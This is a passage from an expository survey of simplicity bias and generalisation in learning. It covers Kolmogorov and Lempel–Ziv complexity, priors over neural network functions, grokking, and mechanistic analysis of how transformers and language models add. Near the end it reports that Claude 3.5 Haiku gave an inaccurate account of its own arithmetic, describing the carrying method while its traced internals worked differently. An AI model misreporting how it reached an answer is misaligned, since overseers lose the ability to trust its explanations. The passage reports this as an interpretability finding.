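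Blier and Ollivier's prequential code for the CIFAR-10 labels was about 120,000 bits shorter than the uniform code. If the training script took 20,000 bits, the saving would still be about 100,000 bits, and the chance of saving that much on random labels is roughly $2^{-100{,}000}$. The labels are therefore far from random, but their shortest *known* description is still long, at nearly one bit per label.

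People also choose which data to collect, and may mostly study what they can compress. They don't build benchmarks from random data such as lottery numbers, for example. People also labeled the photographs in CIFAR-10, so it is unsurprising that the labels follow a rule a brain can apply.

Such selection can't produce regularity by luck. If someone searched a billion random datasets for one that compresses by 100 bits, the chance of finding any would be less than one in $10^{21}$. The regularities in the chosen datasets are therefore real, but these datasets are a poor sample of everything that happens. That matters a great deal to anyone who wants to conclude that the world is simple, though it matters little to an engineer who only wants to solve the problems people care about.

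Regularity in the data so far also doesn't settle what comes next. If every label up to today follows a simple rule, we could live in a world where the rule continues or one where every later label is a coin flip. Both worlds give the data so far exactly the same probability. Wolpert argues similarly that if two universes produce the same experimental record, scientists can't use that record to tell which one they live in. Favoring the world where the rule continues requires a prior. A prior based on program length assigns it a higher probability, because a description of the other world must also specify when the rule stops.

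### Why simple outputs are common

Levin's coding theorem explains why random programs tend to produce simple strings, but it requires a universal machine, and most natural systems are not known to be universal. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version for computable maps that need not be universal.

Take a map $f$ with a finite number of inputs, choose an input at random, and let $P(x)$ be the probability of the output $x$. A program that knows the map and the size of its input space can run through all the inputs, calculate every output's probability, and build Shannon's code from these. An output with probability 1/1,024 then gets a codeword of at most 11 bits, so it can't be complex. In general,

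$$P(x) \le 2^{-K(x \mid f, n) + O(1)},$$

where $n$ specifies the size of the input space. If the map itself has a short description, knowing it hardly helps to describe $x$, and we can replace $K(x \mid f,n)$ by $K(x)$. Since nobody can calculate $K(x)$, Dingle and colleagues use an estimate $\tilde K(x)$ based on compression and arrive at

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b},$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map. This last step is a conjecture that they test, and no longer a theorem. It also requires far more inputs than outputs, a large number of outputs, and a nonlinear map.

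**RNA shapes.** An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of building block, and it folds up when some of the blocks bond with others. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{33}$ chains of length 55 but only about $10^{13}$ bonding patterns, so an average pattern has about $10^{20}$ chains. But fewer than 0.1% of the patterns account for half of all chains. Dingle and colleagues folded 20,000 random chains on a computer, wrote each pattern as a string of bits, and estimated its complexity and probability. The probabilities followed the predicted limit well, with $a = 0.32$ and $b = 3.2$. With these values, a pattern of estimated complexity 40 can have a probability of up to about 1 in 65,000, and one of complexity 100 up to about 1 in 39 billion.

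They found similar results for a model of the body's daily rhythm, a model of financial trading and a set of rules for drawing plants. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* adds protein structures and other systems to the list.

The formula gives only an upper limit on probability, so a simple output may still be rare. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) treats this as a weakness, since the limit then reveals little about an output's actual probability. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), the outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Such inputs are scarce, so random sampling seldom produces these outputs. Complex outputs can also be common as a group. With the RNA numbers, patterns of complexity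 100 could together be more probable than those of complexity 40 if there were more than about 600,000 times as many.

A more serious limitation is that the simplicity of the outputs depends on the simplicity of the map. Dingle and colleagues built a map from a table of 32 by 32 random entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. It multiplies a 32-bit input by the table and turns each number in the result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs again led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these outputs were no simpler than the others. Describing this map takes about 1,024 bits, far more than any single output needs. They then used tables in which each row repeats the one above it, shifted by one place, so that the first row determines the rest. These maps favoured simple outputs only when the first row was very simple.

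So if nature's maps are simple and their inputs are more or less random, the result explains why simple outputs are common. It doesn't explain why the maps should be simple. Dingle and colleagues leave open how many of the patterns in science and engineering come from such maps, and *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* still describes which systems will show the bias as undetermined.

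### Computable, simple, and simple for a given learner

Some people hope physics can show that the world is simple. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy. It goes beyond the ordinary Church–Turing thesis, which covers only calculations that a person could do by following fixed steps.

If the physical thesis is true, and also covers the probabilities of chance events, then Solomonoff's mixture contains the source of whatever data we collect, and the expected sum of its squared errors is finite. But Sterkenburg calls the thesis hard to evaluate. No finite record of measurements could contradict it, because every finite record has some program that prints it. He quotes the statistician Schervish, who in 1985 saw no reason why nature should have the same computability limits as statisticians.

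One answer is that only the forecasters need to be computable. Sterkenburg compares this answer with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which aimed to show that induction succeeds wherever any method does. The regret bound gives $M$ a guarantee of this kind, but $M$ is not itself computable.

Even if the thesis is true, the shortest program for a computable law of nature could be very long. If it were a trillion bits long, the bound for $M$ would allow a regret of a trillion bits, so on any smaller binary dataset $M$ might predict no better than chance.

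A short program for the whole world wouldn't guarantee short descriptions of our data either. A tiny program can print every 1,000-bit string, but most of these strings take about 1,000 bits to describe individually. Similarly, describing where the camera discussed earlier is in the universe may take more bits than describing the laws of physics.

Data can also be simple without being computable. If no program can print a sequence, then no program can print the sequence made by writing each of its bits a thousand times. But the new sequence compresses almost a thousandfold, and a learner that always predicts a repeat of the previous bit gets at least 999 out of every thousand bits right.

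We can't tell from either claim whether the data are simple *in the terms a given learner uses*. The choice of machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, but even a small constant can matter a great deal to a learner. Suppose we rearrange the 1,024 pixel positions of every CIFAR-10 photograph in the same arbitrary way. A program can undo this with fewer than 9,000 extra bits, or far fewer if a short rule generated the rearrangement. But a convolutional network loses the benefit of its design, which is to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. Parity also has a short program, but training from random weights did not come close to finding it in Shaw and colleagues' experiments. On some datasets, a preference for simple functions makes predictions worse.

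Some evidence suggests that different kinds of data are simple in similar ways. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web links into a picture with one pixel per feature. Although neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special relation, a small convolutional network predicted the labels well. Its compressed size was small enough to guarantee most of this accuracy on new data from the same source. They add that nobody can prove the same for all datasets.

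Decades of adapting such networks to popular datasets seem unlikely to explain much of their measured accuracy. Suppose a researcher picks the best of 100 million models by their accuracy on 20,000 test cases. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that, with 99% probability, the chosen model's error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. Choosing among 100 million models uses only about 27 bits of information from the data. The calculation applies only to new cases from the same source, so it doesn't show that the chosen model suits other problems.

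Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the search for a general fact about the world is a mistake. Many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model that specifies which patterns to consider. We can then justify a method by proving that it does well relative to whatever model we supply, and argue for the model separately in each application. The oatmeal learner, for example, would need a reason to think that taste depends on few features, but not a reason to think that the universe is simple. This approach is harder to apply to neural networks, because nobody writes down an explicit model of which functions they tend to learn. The architecture, starting weights and training procedure together determine that.

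## Do neural networks prefer simple functions? 2018 to now

A network's parameter-function map takes each setting of its weights to the function the network then computes. Usually many settings give the same function. If we draw the weights at random, functions with more settings come up more often, so the architecture favours some functions before any training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured which functions the architecture favours.

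### Drawing networks at random

Their network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two layers of 40 units each, and outputs 0 or 1. Each unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so we can write any function of them as a string of 128 outputs. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and the researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them.

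If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. The chance of seeing even one function twice in ten billion draws would be less than one in $10^{18}$. In the experiment, the same functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked them by frequency, the probability of the function at rank $r$ was close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

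This gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the hundredth most common about 1 in 8,900. The formula has no adjustable constants, and drawing the weights from other distributions hardly changed the curve. If the formula holds for all $2^{128}$ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, though, because ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below $10^{-10}$.

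Under this formula, each doubling of the rank adds about 1/128 of the total probability. The first $2^{64}$ functions therefore have about half of the total probability, though they are only one in $2^{64}$ of all functions.

### Lempel–Ziv complexity in place of K

To find out whether the common functions are simple, the researchers needed a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. They used a measure based on an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word is the longest stretch that it can copy from earlier in the string, plus one new bit. With $N_w(x)$ for the number of words and $x'$ for the string read backwards, the complexity of a string of $n$ bits is

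$$K_{LZ}(x) = \log n \cdot \frac{N_w(x) + N_w(x')}{2}.$$

A string of all zeros or all ones has a complexity of $\log n$, which is 7 bits for $n = 128$. If we list the inputs in numerical order, the function that returns its last input bit gives the string 010101…, which splits into the words 0, 1 and the rest of the string. The function that returns its first input bit gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which also splits into three words. Both functions have a complexity of 21 bits.

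In a sample of 100 million draws, every function with a high probability had a low complexity. The probabilities stayed below a limit of the form

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a K_{LZ}(f) + b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$. This is the limit that Dingle and colleagues had tested on RNA shapes. It should apply here because the parameter-function map has a short description: put the weights into the network and evaluate it on every input.

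Lempel–Ziv complexity is a crude approximation of $K$. It is high for the digits of pi, and it can change when we list the inputs in another order. But Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar curves with other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and how often changing one input changes the output. They also drew random weights for a convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The more probable labellings were again simpler, although the researchers had to estimate the probabilities with a formula for infinitely wide networks.

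### How strong the preference has to be

Favouring simple functions isn't enough for good predictions, because complex functions are far more numerous. Suppose a learner draws random networks until one gives the right answer on every training example. This is equivalent to using Bayes' rule with the random-weight probabilities as the prior. Say the true function has a complexity of 20 bits and the learner sees 64 of its 128 answers. Nearly all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions have a complexity near 128 bits, and one in $2^{64}$ of these fits the 64 answers, so about $2^{64}$ complex functions remain.

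| Prior weight of a function with complexity $K$ | Weight of the true function | Total weight of the complex rivals |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-K}$ | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-64}$ |
| $2^{-K/2}$ | $2^{-10}$ | 1 |
| 1 for every function | 1 | $2^{64}$ |

With the prior in the middle row, a 20-bit function is $2^{54}$ times as probable as a 128-bit one. But the rivals together are still about a thousand times as probable as the true function, and a typical rival is right on only half of the unseen inputs. With the prior in the top row, the true function is much more probable than all its rivals combined.

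In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the prior. When the random weights in a deep network are small, its responses to two similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. When the weights are large, small differences grow, and the network's outputs look more like random strings. Physicists call the first regime ordered and the second chaotic.

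According to the preprint of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), the prior with a weight scale of 1 was very close to that of a ReLU network. With a scale of 8, in the chaotic regime, the prior still favoured simple functions strongly compared with uniform sampling, but networks no longer generalised well on simple targets. The middle row of the table has the same problem. Mingard and colleagues conclude that, for networks to generalise well, the probability of a function has to fall with its complexity at the same rate as the number of functions grows. By combining the prior with an estimate of how well functions fit the data, they accurately predicted the distribution of functions that trained networks learned.

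This preference helps only with structured targets. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their small network, it made more errors on unseen inputs as the target function became more complex. On truly random functions, it did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse.

### Is training like drawing at random?

The usual way to train a large network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss on one small random batch of examples, then repeats this with another batch. Nobody trains large networks by drawing random weights until a set fits the data. In principle, SGD could tend to find quite different functions from the ones random weights produce.

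There is a theoretical reason to expect some similarity. Choosing batches at random adds noise to each step, and *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares the weights' movement to that of a particle drifting downhill while random collisions push it around. If the noise were constant, equally strong in every direction, and of the right strength, SGD could sample weights from a Bayesian posterior. It would then end up more often in broad low-loss regions than in narrow ones of the same depth.

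Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the probability that training finds a given function with that function's Bayesian probability. They used the seven-input network and training sets of 118 of the 128 answers, which left ten answers open, so 1,024 functions fit each set. The two probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. Plain SGD failed to fit the training data, so they used two variants of it. The agreement was much worse when they calculated the Bayesian probabilities with a smaller spread of weights.

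Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the comparison for several standard networks and datasets in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). The two probabilities again correlated closely, and a tiny fraction of functions had most of the probability under both methods. They conclude that SGD acts "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser", so it isn't the main source of the preference for simple functions. They also report that the choice of training method has smaller effects, which the Bayesian calculation misses.

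If training does work like random drawing, the prior leads to a guarantee. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that random weights give the right label on all $m$ training examples. A result from PAC-Bayes theory, which extends PAC learning to learners that choose rules at random, then limits the expected error $\epsilon$ on new examples:

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

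The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. One task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 after training on 10,000 MNIST images. For a convolutional network, the bound on the error was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. This bound means that random weights would produce all 10,000 labels with probability roughly $2^{-2{,}000}$, compared with $2^{-10{,}000}$ for coin flips. On a similar task with CIFAR-10 photographs, the bound was 48.5%, hardly better than guessing, while the actual error was 32.0%.

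### The volume hypothesis

Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks generalise well because, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that don't. Later tests of this volume hypothesis seemed to contradict each other. Peleg and Hein (2024) used training sets of up to 32 examples and drew random weights until the network fitted them. They found that the resulting network generalised worse than one trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger training sets and a simulation method from physics. In many of their models, the typical network that fitted the data generalised about as well as a trained one, or better.

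Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the size of the training set explains the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, so there are $2^{75{,}958}$ possible networks, and drawing networks at random until one fits 600 labels would be hopeless.

They used the Wang–Landau algorithm instead, a random walk through the possible networks. At each step, the walk proposes flipping a few weights and measures the new network's accuracy on the training and test data. Let $g$ be the estimated number of networks with the current pair of accuracies, and $g'$ the estimated number with the proposed pair. The walk accepts the change with probability $\min(1, g/g')$, then raises the estimate for the pair where it ends up. Common pairs therefore become harder to enter, which pushes the walk towards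 rare ones, such as those with perfect training accuracy. Once the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers. The algorithm then repeats the process with smaller increases. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table gives test accuracy in percent for the smallest network. The "typical" column shows the most common accuracy among networks that fit all the training data. Gradient descent uses every training example at each step, and SGD uses small batches. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

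| Dataset | Training examples | Typical | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

On MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent shrank from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points, but the accuracies also got closer to 100%, which left less room for a gap. With 30 examples, the typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. For a deeper network on MNIST, the gap in percentage points grew from 8.3 to 12.6 between 300 and 600 examples. So the results support the explanation only in part, and for training sets far smaller than usual.

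The training method matters when data are scarce. The random choice of batches probably doesn't explain this, since gradient descent without it mostly did better than SGD.

Pakman and colleagues also regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. Whether a weight setting generalises well depends on the target function, which the training data don't determine. The volume hypothesis can therefore be true only for target functions that the architecture favours.

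### Tasks that need more complex functions

If the preference comes from the architecture, researchers should be able to change it and see which tasks benefit. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with activation functions learned separately for each dataset. An activation function turns a unit's summed input into its output. They described each candidate by about 50 points joined by straight lines, trained a network with it, and adjusted the points to improve accuracy on data not used in that training. They repeated this with new starting weights and new splits of the data so that the activation function would also work in later training runs.

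For image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. But when the same networks had to predict the digit in an MNIST picture as a number (so that answering 8 for a 3 is worse than answering 4), the learned functions gave clearly better accuracy. The researchers measured complexity by adding up how much a network's output rose and fell along a straight line from one training input to another. More complex networks were more accurate on the numerical tasks, but not on classification.

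They also tried 16 tabular datasets. Neural networks often do worse than decision trees on such data, where a small change in an input, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. The learned activation functions closed this gap. Accuracy peaked at low complexity on some datasets and at high complexity on others.

Showing that complexity itself caused the gains is harder. On one image dataset, ReLU networks and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracies at the same complexity, so the learned activation functions must also change something that the complexity measure doesn't capture.

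### Simple rules that fail elsewhere

A rule can also be simple, predict well on the training data, and still fail later. Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds in its training pictures are in front of water. It can learn to recognise the background and ignore the bird. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict when a network will learn such a shortcut. An ideal learner with $N$ examples picks the model $p$ that minimises

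$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the model's description and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the true probabilities.

With invented numbers, a model that uses the background might take 100 bits to describe, plus 0.3 bits per label. One that uses the shape of the bird might take 1,000 bits, plus 0.05 per label. A third might take 5,000 bits and need none for the labels, because it uses every clue in the picture, including signs of which photographer took it (some photographers mostly visit lakes). The background model has the shortest total up to 3,600 examples, and the bird-shape model has the shortest from there to 80,000. Beyond that, the third model has the shortest total, though it may fail on pictures by a new photographer. More data therefore make the learner more reliable at first and less reliable later.

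Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured MNIST digits. The colour of a digit is a simple but unreliable clue, and a pattern at the edge of the picture is a more complex one, because the network has to memorise many such patterns. They report that networks switch between clues in the way the theory predicts. But the test measures description length with prequential codes, so a clue counts as simple if such a network learns it quickly. The theory may therefore predict a network's choices well whether or not the network prefers short programs.

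The general advice to prefer simple rules can therefore mislead. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends the opposite for problems that have gone unsolved for decades, because a very small network that seems to solve one has probably found a shortcut.

### Is this Occam's razor?

Valle Pérez and colleagues cautiously suggested that networks might approximate universal induction, because their prior might resemble Solomonoff's. Mingard and colleagues also pointed to a similarity between the two priors. Sterkenburg finds the evidence about the prior interesting but rejects this reading of it. A prior that follows Lempel–Ziv complexity is one bias, tied to one compression algorithm. Calling it a proxy for a universal prior suggests that it shares the universal prior's guarantee of success on all computable sources, which no computable method can have. He thinks the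 next step is to find out which kinds of data this bias suits.

The experiments support much of this. Solomonoff induction would learn to predict a good pseudo-random generator with a fixed seed, but Valle Pérez and colleagues don't expect networks to. For tables of 128 answers, it is unclear what a comparison with $K$ would mean, because the choice of universal machine may well change $K$ by more than 128 bits. But the small networks did better than guessing on some functions with the highest Lempel–Ziv complexity, so their bias must favor some regularities that the Lempel–Ziv measure doesn't capture.

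In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) extend the objection to other explanations of why networks generalise after fitting their training data perfectly. Classical learning theory's theorems about simplicity concern whole *classes* of functions. If a class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a function from it that fits many examples will probably also do well on new ones. The recent explanations instead call an individual function simple because it has small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to good predictions, and that calling a function simple only makes an assumption about the data look like a familiar principle.

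Short descriptions do appear in a well-known theorem that Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published in 1987. There are fewer than $2^{100}$ rules with descriptions shorter than 100 bits. A rule that errs on more than 1% of inputs has a probability of at most $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$, of fitting 10,000 random examples. The chance that at least one of these short but inaccurate rules fits is then below one in $10^{13}$, so a short rule that fits all the examples almost certainly errs on at most 1% of inputs.

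But the proof depends only on the number of rules. Any other list of $2^{100}$ rules, fixed before seeing the data, would give the same guarantee, even if every rule on it were very long. Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam’s Razor*, uses this theorem to argue that PAC learning does not support Occam's razor. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* illustrates the point by numbering all programs and keeping only those whose number is prime. Most of the programs kept are long, but they are still few enough for a guarantee.

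Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann leaves out key elements of the definition of an Occam algorithm. They argue that his "Anti-Occam" algorithms, which favour the most complex hypotheses, are impossible once these elements are included. Their reply predates the two 2026 papers and answers only Herrmann's earlier argument. Being right about the definition would not by itself show that short rules are more often true.

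The PAC-Bayes bound fills part of the gap that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, because it connects the probability of individual functions to their errors. It holds for every prior, simple or not, and requires only that random weights reproduce the training labels with a high enough probability. The researchers estimated this probability for the MNIST digits and found it high enough, so they didn't have to assume that the network's bias fits these data. The bound still depends on training resembling random drawing, which it does only roughly. It also covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so a network that recognises water birds by the water can satisfy it.

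## Algorithms found inside trained networks, 2022 to now

A bound on a network's errors doesn't show how the network computes its answers, so researchers have to examine the weights. The best-understood case is a small transformer that adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113.

### Generalising long after fitting the data

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The table of sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Researchers train a network on some entries and test it on the rest.

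In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced experiments of this kind, using tables modulo 97. They gave the network each number as a separate symbol, so it had no information about digits or order. In one run, a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps but showed little sign of generalising before 100,000. It took almost a million steps to get nearly all the other entries right. They called this late generalisation "grokking".

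The delay before generalising grows quickly as the training set shrinks. One table used for training listed the results of combining reorderings of five objects. When the training set held 25–30% of that table, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise as it did with most other changes to training.

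The networks failed to learn some rules. When trained for 100,000 steps on up to 95% of the table for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, they only memorised the entries in their training data. A program for this rule is hardly longer than one for addition, so a short program is not enough to make a rule learnable.

Grokking also doesn't prove that a learner has found an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression and other methods that aren't neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed it to the size of the weights. They produced grokking on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

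### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network does after it has grokked addition modulo 113. Their transformer had one layer and about 227,000 weights. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the table, and it generalised after around 10,000 passes through the training data. They describe its procedure in four steps:

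1. **Put each number on a circle.** The network represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and does the same for $b$. With $k = 1$, the numbers would sit around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. With $k = 14$, each increase of 1 moves the point 14/113 of a turn.
2. **Add the angles.** With $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$ for the two angles, the middle of the network uses the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$ and the matching one for the sine.
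3. **Compare the total with every possible answer.** For each $c$ from 0 to 112, the output weights calculate $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This equals 1 if $c$ is correct and is smaller otherwise.
4. **Add up the results for several values of $k$.** The answer with the highest total gets the highest probability.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency barely distinguishes some wrong answers from the correct one. With $k = 14$, eight steps make almost a full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. With $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.6.

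Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by using a Fourier transform to split the weights into waves. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, reproduced the output weights with an error below 0.55%. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 mostly followed a simple formula in a single frequency. The network's four attention heads combine information from the two numbers. Two of them helped with the multiplication in step 2, and the other two seemed only to amplify the signal.

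Patterns in the weights could still be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers changed parts of the network and measured the log loss again. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.73 nats.

| Change to the network | Log loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 units by their fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten wave directions in the middle layer's output | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
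| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove all but the five key frequencies from the final scores | $0.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Keeping only the parts of the network that belong to the procedure slightly improves its performance, while removing them makes it worse than guessing. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, used the same procedure with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies varied between networks.

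This is strong evidence that the network's internal steps carry out an algorithm, though one more limited than ordinary addition. The network has a separate entry for each of its 113 symbols and can't take a 114th as input, so it generalises to new pairs of those numbers but not to new numbers.

The procedure formed gradually. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss at earlier stages of training, first with only the key frequencies and then with everything except them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples without using these frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly for the training examples, while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss fell suddenly only in the next phase, which lasted until about pass 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. The review *Understanding AI from the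 Inside* (2026) still calls grokking the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated such measures of hidden progress.

Weight decay seems to drive the change, because the rotation procedure fits the data with smaller weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, these networks never generalised. But Power and colleagues' network did generalise in a million-step run on division without weight decay, so weight decay can't be necessary in every setting.

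### The table, the rule and the weights

The procedure is much shorter than the table it reproduces. An answer between 0 and 112 takes $\log 113 = 6.82$ bits. The last two lengths below assume 8 bits for each stored number.

| Description | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| All 12,769 answers | 87,100 |
| Answers for $a \le b$ only, since order doesn't matter | 43,900 |
| Answers in a 30% training set | 26,100 |
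| Ten stored sines and cosines for each of the 113 symbols | 9,000 |
| Rule that calculates them from five frequencies | a few hundred |

Choosing five frequencies out of 56 takes 22 bits, and specifying their strengths takes another 40. The rest of the last entry encodes the instructions. The fourth entry leaves out the layers that combine the numbers. A program that adds and takes the remainder would be shorter still, so the network's method is short but not the shortest.

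The network's weights take up about 7.3 million bits at 32 bits each. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of this is needed. They trained transformers on the four basic arithmetic operations modulo 113. At many points in training, they rounded a copy of the weights and replaced the weight matrices with simpler approximations, keeping the change in loss below a set limit, and then compressed the result with bzip2. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those made by compressing the weights directly, whose size barely changed during training.

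The measured complexity of regularised networks rose while they memorised, peaked, and then fell as they generalised. Unregularised networks never generalised, and their complexity generally rose and stayed high. The pattern held for different tolerances on the loss.

DeMoss and colleagues conclude that complexity explains grokking better than the size of the weights. Weights kept small by weight decay can still store details in their low-order digits. To prevent this, the researchers added random noise to the weights during training, as Hinton and van Camp had done, and penalised complicated matrices. Their networks could be compressed more than those trained with weight decay alone.

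But in Nanda's network, the rule took shape well before the test loss fell, and for a while the network contained both the rule and the memorised answers. The fall in complexity may mostly reflect the removal of the memorised answers, so its timing doesn't show that finding the rule caused it.

The compressed networks probably also have much longer descriptions than the rule. DeMoss and colleagues used their measurements in a bound on test error that depends on the length of the network's description. With the 2,554 training examples they used for addition, the bound falls below 100% only for descriptions shorter than about 5,000 bits. None of their networks had a description short enough to give a useful bound.

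A similar comparison may explain when grokking happens. Varma and colleagues (2023) compared how large a network's weights must be to memorise its training data and to follow a general rule. Memorising requires larger weights as examples are added, while the rule does not, so weight decay favours the rule once the training set is large enough. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if trained further on a much smaller set, and experiments confirmed this.

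If the rule takes 500 bits, a list of answers becomes longer than the rule after 74 examples, and the networks that learned addition had thousands of examples. Evidently, either minimising the size of the weights is a poor substitute for minimising description length on data sets this small, or training doesn't find the minimum.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from text along with everything else, without a separate training phase for it. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked for the units that Llama 3 and several other models use for short sums. They found that a small share of units each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number or a result within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit it. Together, these partial rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy. They called this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm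 nor a memorised table.

Several rough heuristics can identify an exact answer when they overlap. For example, three made-up heuristics could solve 226 − 68. The first raises the scores of all answers from 150 to 180, and the second raises the scores of answers that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both. The third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and only 158 fits all three.

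The rotation procedure works similarly, since each of its five frequencies also favours many wrong answers, but a single formula generates all five patterns for every pair of inputs. If a model uses a thousand heuristics and each needs its own description, the model's description will be long, and if some heuristics are missing for certain inputs, the model will be wrong on those inputs.

Other evidence suggests that language models have some of this common structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of several periods, including 10 and 100. They argue that the models add by rotating along these circles. Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When the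 researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

Researchers can agree on most of these observations and still disagree about whether to call the result an algorithm. They disagree partly about how much detail to use when describing the steps, as with the two versions of Euclid's algorithm. But whatever we call its method, a model that fails on slightly longer numbers hasn't learned addition in any useful sense.

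### Good predictions from a wrong map

Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's predictions are consistent with any single underlying world. They trained transformers on New York taxi routes written as lists of turns. The models almost always proposed legal turns, which might suggest that they had learned the street map.

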